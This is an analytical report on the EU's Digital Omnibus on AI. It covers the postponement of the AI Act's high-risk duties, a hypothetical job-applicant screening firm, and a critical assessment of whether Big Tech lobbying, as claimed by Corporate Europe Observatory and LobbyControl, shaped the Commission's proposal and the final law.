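LobbyControl would answer that European companies may ask for a change that mainly helps their suppliers. This argument has some merit, because many European products run on US models, and every additional product that reaches the market can bring the model's owner more revenue. Hacker and colleagues describe how small European firms carry the full responsibility for a high-risk system but have little power to get the necessary technical information from the large company whose model they use. A later deadline does not correct that imbalance. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, called the Digital Omnibus on AI a step forward. But it conceded, as Niestadt reports, that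 simplification alone would not reduce dependence on foreign technology. It wanted public buyers to prefer European suppliers.

But several companies interviewed by Hacker and colleagues said that strict rules favour large US firms, which can absorb the cost. A representative of Jungheinrich, a forklift maker, said that big providers such as Adobe and Microsoft already offered a solid basis for compliance, while smaller vendors had major shortcomings. If customers choose Microsoft because it looks legally safer, a delay may help its small European competitors.

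Both effects can occur together, and nobody has measured which is larger. The postponement applies equally to US and European suppliers of high-risk systems, and it does not change the duties for general-purpose models, where US companies are strongest. The claim that weaker rules chiefly help Big Tech is therefore more plausible for the data proposal, which would make personal data easier to access for training, than for the delay. LobbyControl's figures on lobbying budgets show who had the means to push for a change, but not who benefits from it.

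### A system for screening job applicants

A firm with 40 employees might sell software for ranking job applications. The software is high-risk because employment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses. Under the original timetable, a new product would have had to meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026.

*MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators can learn from applying the Act, lists what Articles 9 to 15 require of the supplier. For this product, the firm would have to look for ways the ranking could harm people, such as by marking down career gaps, and reduce those risks. It would have to examine its training data, since past hiring records may contain discrimination. It would need technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions that tell employers about the system's limits, and a design that lets a recruiter overrule the ranking. It would also have to show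 that the software is accurate, robust and secure. The firm could certify all this itself, as most suppliers of high-risk systems can, according to *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

The firm would have had difficulty with questions such as how big a gap between men's and women's scores is acceptable, because in August 2026 there would have been no listed standard to consult. It could have chosen a test, explained the choice and hoped that the authority agreed.

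The postponement moves the start of these duties to 2 December 2027. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that their content has not changed. The firm can spread the cost and wait for the standards. It can also do nothing and sell the product before the new date, so that the exemption for systems already on the market covers it. An applicant's loss may therefore last much longer than 16 months, depending on which software the employer bought and when. The duties might also change before they start. Hacker and colleagues propose moving employment from the high-risk list to a separate directive on AI at work because labour law would suit the risks better, not because the risks are small.

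Some safeguards still apply to such systems, so Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl exaggerate when they say that the systems can now enter the market without any. Discrimination in hiring is illegal whether or not a computer is involved. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions, although the Commission has proposed to loosen that rule. The Act already bans most emotion recognition at work, and since August 2026 applicants interviewed by a chatbot must be told that it is one.

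Most of these protections help only after something has gone wrong, and only if the applicant notices. A woman the software ranks too low will usually just receive a rejection. To challenge it, she would need to know that software ranked her and how it treated other candidates. Until the high-risk duties apply, the Act does not require the supplier to test for that bias in advance or to build in logs that could help her prove it.

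## Did the Digital Omnibus on AI follow Big Tech's lobbying?

The Digital Omnibus partly matched what Big Tech had lobbied for. On three important points, the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act that Big Tech companies or their associations had requested, though it usually gave them less than they wanted. Nobody has shown that their lobbying caused those changes. The biggest change, the delay, had so many other supporters that the Commission would probably have proposed a delay without any request from Google or Meta.

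### The January 2026 analysis

The case for influence rests mainly on *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back*. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published it on 14 January 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Two European NGOs denounce stranglehold of US giants behind digital simplification 'omnibus'*. *Article by article* lists no individual authors and appeared after Bank had left LobbyControl, so it is not evidence of his views.

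Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared individual changes in the Commission's package with lobbying papers. For each change, they explained the harm they expected and printed the proposed wording beside passages in which companies or associations had asked for something similar. Many of the papers are responses to the Commission's autumn 2025 call for evidence. Others come from the German parliament's lobby register or are letters to governments.

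Readers can check every comparison, which is a strength. But the two groups looked only for matches. They quote eight companies and associations, while the call for evidence alone drew 513 responses, enough that almost any change would have had a supporter. They do not count the requests that the Commission ignored or the changes that Big Tech had not requested.

The Commission's proposal contains 33 numbered amendments to the AI Act, and the analysis covers only a handful. It leaves out the proposal to end companies' duty to ensure AI literacy, which the Commission expected to save them more than any other change. (The final law kept a weaker duty to support staff's AI literacy without guaranteeing any particular level.) It also leaves out the plan to have the Commission's AI Office supervise AI built into very large platforms and search engines. That plan is hard to call a concession to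 Google or Meta, because it would spare them from dealing with many national authorities but also put them under a single supervisor with the power to fine them. The Commission wanted 53 full-time posts for this supervision.

It is also hard to tell which companies are behind a given demand. Several of the quotations come from DIGITALEUROPE, an association whose members include all the Big Tech companies but also European manufacturers and software firms such as Siemens and SAP. One of the main requests in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) was to regulate AI in products through the laws for each sector, which matters far more to a maker of medical devices than to a search engine company.

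### The three AI Act findings

The table compares the requests that the two groups found against the Commission's text and the law as adopted. Dot Europe is a Brussels association with Big Tech members, and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a US one.

| Change | Request | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later start for high-risk duties | CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE: at least 12 months after standards or other guidance appear. Meta: pause the Act's implementation and enforcement | Six months (stand-alone systems) or twelve months (products) after the Commission confirms that support is available; at the latest December 2027 and August 2028 | Fixed dates: 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
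| No registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | DIGITALEUROPE: no mandatory registration of any AI system. Dot Europe: none where the provider gives concrete reasons | Registration ends; the provider keeps a written assessment, which authorities can request | Registration stays, with a shorter form |
| Wider use of sensitive data to correct bias | Google and ITI: extend the permission from high-risk systems to all AI systems and general-purpose models | Extended to all systems and models where "necessary" | Extended to all systems and models where "strictly necessary", for serious biases only |

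On the delay, the Commission took up the idea of tying the start date to the standards, but it gave suppliers of stand-alone systems half the time that CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE wanted. Its proposal would also have let it start that period based on its own guidelines, even if no harmonised standard was ready.

The law that Parliament and the governments adopted is closer to CCIA's wishes than the proposal was, because it fixes the latest dates that the Commission had allowed and so rules out an earlier start. Niestadt reports that CCIA had asked for exactly those fixed dates in its response to the proposal. This match does not show that CCIA caused the change. The law's stated reason for the new dates is that standards, guidance and national authorities were late, which is a reason for a delay but not for choosing fixed dates over flexible ones. In the same response, CCIA asked for six more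 months to start marking AI-generated content, but the lawmakers shortened that period instead.

The two groups also say, citing the Center for Democracy and Technology, that the delay would obstruct the Act's bans on the most dangerous systems. Those bans had applied since February 2025 and the proposal left them in force, so any obstruction would have to be indirect.

The two groups' criticism of the registration change is largely right but goes too far. They write that the change would "remove any possibility of public oversight" of a company's decision that its system is not high-risk. Under the proposal, the company would still have had to document that decision before selling the system and show the document to an authority on request. But an authority can only ask about a system it knows exists, and the public would not have seen anything. The EU's data protection authorities also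 opposed deleting the registration requirement.

Big Tech's associations did not get what they wanted on registration. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to abolish it altogether, which the proposal did not do. The proposal did include the narrower exemption that Dot Europe wanted, but lawmakers took it out. They did remove the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available from the registration form. People who consult the database will see that a company has exempted its system and on which legal condition, but not how it reached that conclusion.

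The two groups correctly say that the permission to use sensitive data to counter bias now extends to all AI systems, but they quote the wrong clause to support this. They quote the first paragraph of the new Article 4a, which covers only providers of high-risk systems and mostly repeats the existing rule. The extension is in the second paragraph.

The two groups also end their quotation just before the safeguards. A company may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It must restrict access to the data, must not pass them on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. The groups' warning about "intrusive gathering" of personal data to train AI systems therefore overstates what the clause allows. But Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that the Commission also lowered the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary",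 which would have helped the groups' case had they not overlooked it.

The lawmakers restored the stricter test and limited the wider permission to biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. But they kept the extension to all systems and models, so the core of Google's request is now law. Of the three findings, this is the closest match between a Big Tech company's request and the outcome. The change also has a public justification, since a firm can hardly test whether its software ranks applicants differently by ethnic origin without some information about their ethnic origin. The data protection authorities asked for strict limits on the practice. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reply that, according to research, such corrections are often ineffective. That is a reason to doubt the policy, but it isn't evidence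 of where the policy came from.

### The privacy findings

The analysis also covers the separate proposal on data and privacy, where some matches are closer. DIGITALEUROPE wanted the law to clarify that data stripped of names are not personal data for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify the people concerned, and the Commission proposed nearly that. CCIA wanted firmer legal ground for training AI on personal data without consent, and the Commission proposed that too. Other matches are loose. In August 2025 Google asked the German government to let companies refuse people's requests for their own data when answering would take "disproportionate effort". The Commission instead proposed allowing refusal when the person is abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. Both changes would weaken the same right, but on different grounds. None of these proposals is law yet, and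 the governments have rejected the narrower definition of personal data.

### Money, staff and access

Tech companies spend more on lobbying the EU than any other industry. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) reports that a 29 October 2025 study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the industry's annual spending at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021.

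The figures come from the EU Transparency Register, where companies declare a range instead of an exact sum. According to *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, a translated German news report, the two groups used the lowest value of each range except the bottom one (up to €10,000), which they counted as €5,000. If the declarations are honest, the true total must be higher than €151 million. That total covers the whole industry, not just Big Tech. Ten companies account for about a third of it, led by Meta with €10 million.

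The number of full-time-equivalent lobbyists rose from 699 to 890, according to The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*. The European Parliament has 720 members. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that 437 of the lobbyists hold passes to the Parliament and that companies declared 146 meetings in the first half of 2025. MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) gives an average of three meetings a day and lists AI as the most lobbied topic. The two meeting counts probably cover different institutions, because 146 in six months is little more than one per working day.

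The two groups extended their analysis to all industries in LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), published in June. They found 173 companies and associations that each declared spending at least €1 million a year on lobbying, for a total of €381.75 million. Tech spent the most, at €73 million, followed by finance at €66.75 million and energy at €52 million. The tech figure is lower than the previous autumn's €151 million because it includes only the 23 biggest spenders.

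These numbers depend on a voluntary register with many errors. The two groups dropped 16 entries because the declared spending looked implausibly high, and they believe other companies declare too little. After they complained about an earlier edition, entries were corrected by almost €48 million in total, about 95% of it through reductions and deletions. The increase over time is more reliable than any single total, though better reporting could account for some of it.

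Meeting attendance is a better measure of access to the Commission than spending. The Commission held five "reality check" workshops on the Digital Omnibus. Of the 138 participants, LobbyControl counted 114 companies and nine civil society organisations. The report also cites figures from the news service Table.Media on meetings with commissioners' closest staff in 2025: 40% were with companies, 29% with business associations and 16% with NGOs. Under the previous Commission, the NGOs' share was 22%.

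The Commission describes a more open process in the explanatory text of its proposal. Besides the workshops and the call for evidence, it lists three public consultations in spring 2025, which drew 718 responses in total, and a survey answered by 106 small and medium-sized firms. It concludes that most participants wanted the digital rules to be simpler to apply. It also mentions "a large number of bilateral meetings" without saying how many it held or with whom.

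According to Niestadt, small firms that answered the call for evidence asked for guidance, support tools and easier compliance rather than changes to the law. The Commission chose to change the law, as several business representatives had wanted. This fits the suspicion that it listened more to large companies, although SMEunited, an association of small firms, also wanted the start date tied to the standards.

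### Agreement and influence

A legislative proposal may match a lobby paper because the paper shaped it, or because both address the same problem. The missing standards were a problem for nearly every supplier of high-risk systems. Two governments, the European chief executives and Draghi had called for a delay before the Commission proposed one. On 23 October 2025, the leaders of all member states called for "ambitious simplification packages", including on digital rules. The European telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA later welcomed the end of the registration duty and wanted a longer delay than the Commission had proposed.

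Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl are careful in one case to distinguish between who benefits from a change and who caused it. They conclude that insurers' lobbying was probably decisive for the weaker rules on automated decisions, even though Big Tech would benefit as well. They do not make this distinction for the AI Act, where they write that a year-long campaign by Big Tech and the Trump administration "has clearly paid off".

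The failed demands are also evidence that Big Tech did not simply get its way. The Commission did not propose the two-year pause that the chief executives wanted, and it left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged. Those duties affect Google, Microsoft and Meta most directly, and CCIA had been more worried about them than about anything else in the Act, so if Big Tech had dictated the text, it would probably have changed them.

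Meta was not satisfied. In a paper for the Irish government, which was about to take over the Council presidency, the company wrote that the Digital Omnibus "falls significantly short" and called for a complete overhaul of the EU's digital rules. This doesn't prove that Meta's lobbying failed, because lobbyists routinely ask for more than they expect to get. Digital rights groups believe that concessions lead to such demands. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that the final law weakens the AI Act and "emboldens industry lobbying".

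Some of the later gains went to industries other than Big Tech. In March 2026 several business organisations asked lawmakers to handle AI in regulated products through the laws for each sector. The final law does this for machinery, which Lewis Silkin notes is now outside the direct scope of the high-risk rules. The Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. It had not originally proposed moving machinery to sector law, and the change helps machine builders far more than Big Tech.

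There are still good reasons to suspect influence. The standards were already late in July 2025, when the Commission ruled out any pause, so their lateness alone cannot explain why it proposed one in November. Companies can also lobby through others. LobbyControl reports that Meta coordinated a 2024 open letter, "EU needs AI", in the name of European business, and that at least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or were close partners. No similar finding is known for the chief executives' letter of July 2025. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, describes how Big Tech funds think tanks whose work tends to support its positions. Researchers at these think tanks may sincerely believe what they write, and officials may then hear the same argument from several apparently separate sources.

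Tech companies may also have exerted influence through the US government. In February 2025 the Meta lobbyist Joel Kaplan said the company would seek President Trump's help when it felt that EU rules discriminated against it. If the Commission gave way to the US government on a point that Meta had raised with Washington, that would also be influence, but you couldn't detect it by comparing lobby papers.

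LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory themselves write that corporate lobbyists are now "pushing at an open door". If so, the Commission already wanted to deregulate, and lobbying may have affected the details of the Omnibus more than its overall direction.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the Commission. The most useful documents would be dated drafts of the proposal, minutes of meetings with companies, and emails about those meetings. The evidence of influence would be strong if a clause was missing from the drafts before a company asked for it, appeared soon afterwards in similar words, and had no other important supporter. It would be stronger still if officials had advised against the clause. The missing impact assessment might have recorded the alternatives, although the Commission said there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared".

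The extended permission to process sensitive data would be the best place to start checking for Google's influence. Google named the article it wanted to change and said how far the permission should extend, and the Commission's text extends it that far. If the Commission's drafts already contained the extension before Google's submission, the submission was not its source. If it appeared only later, officials would need to explain where else they got the idea. The lobby papers published so far show what Google asked for, but not what was in the Commission's drafts at the time.
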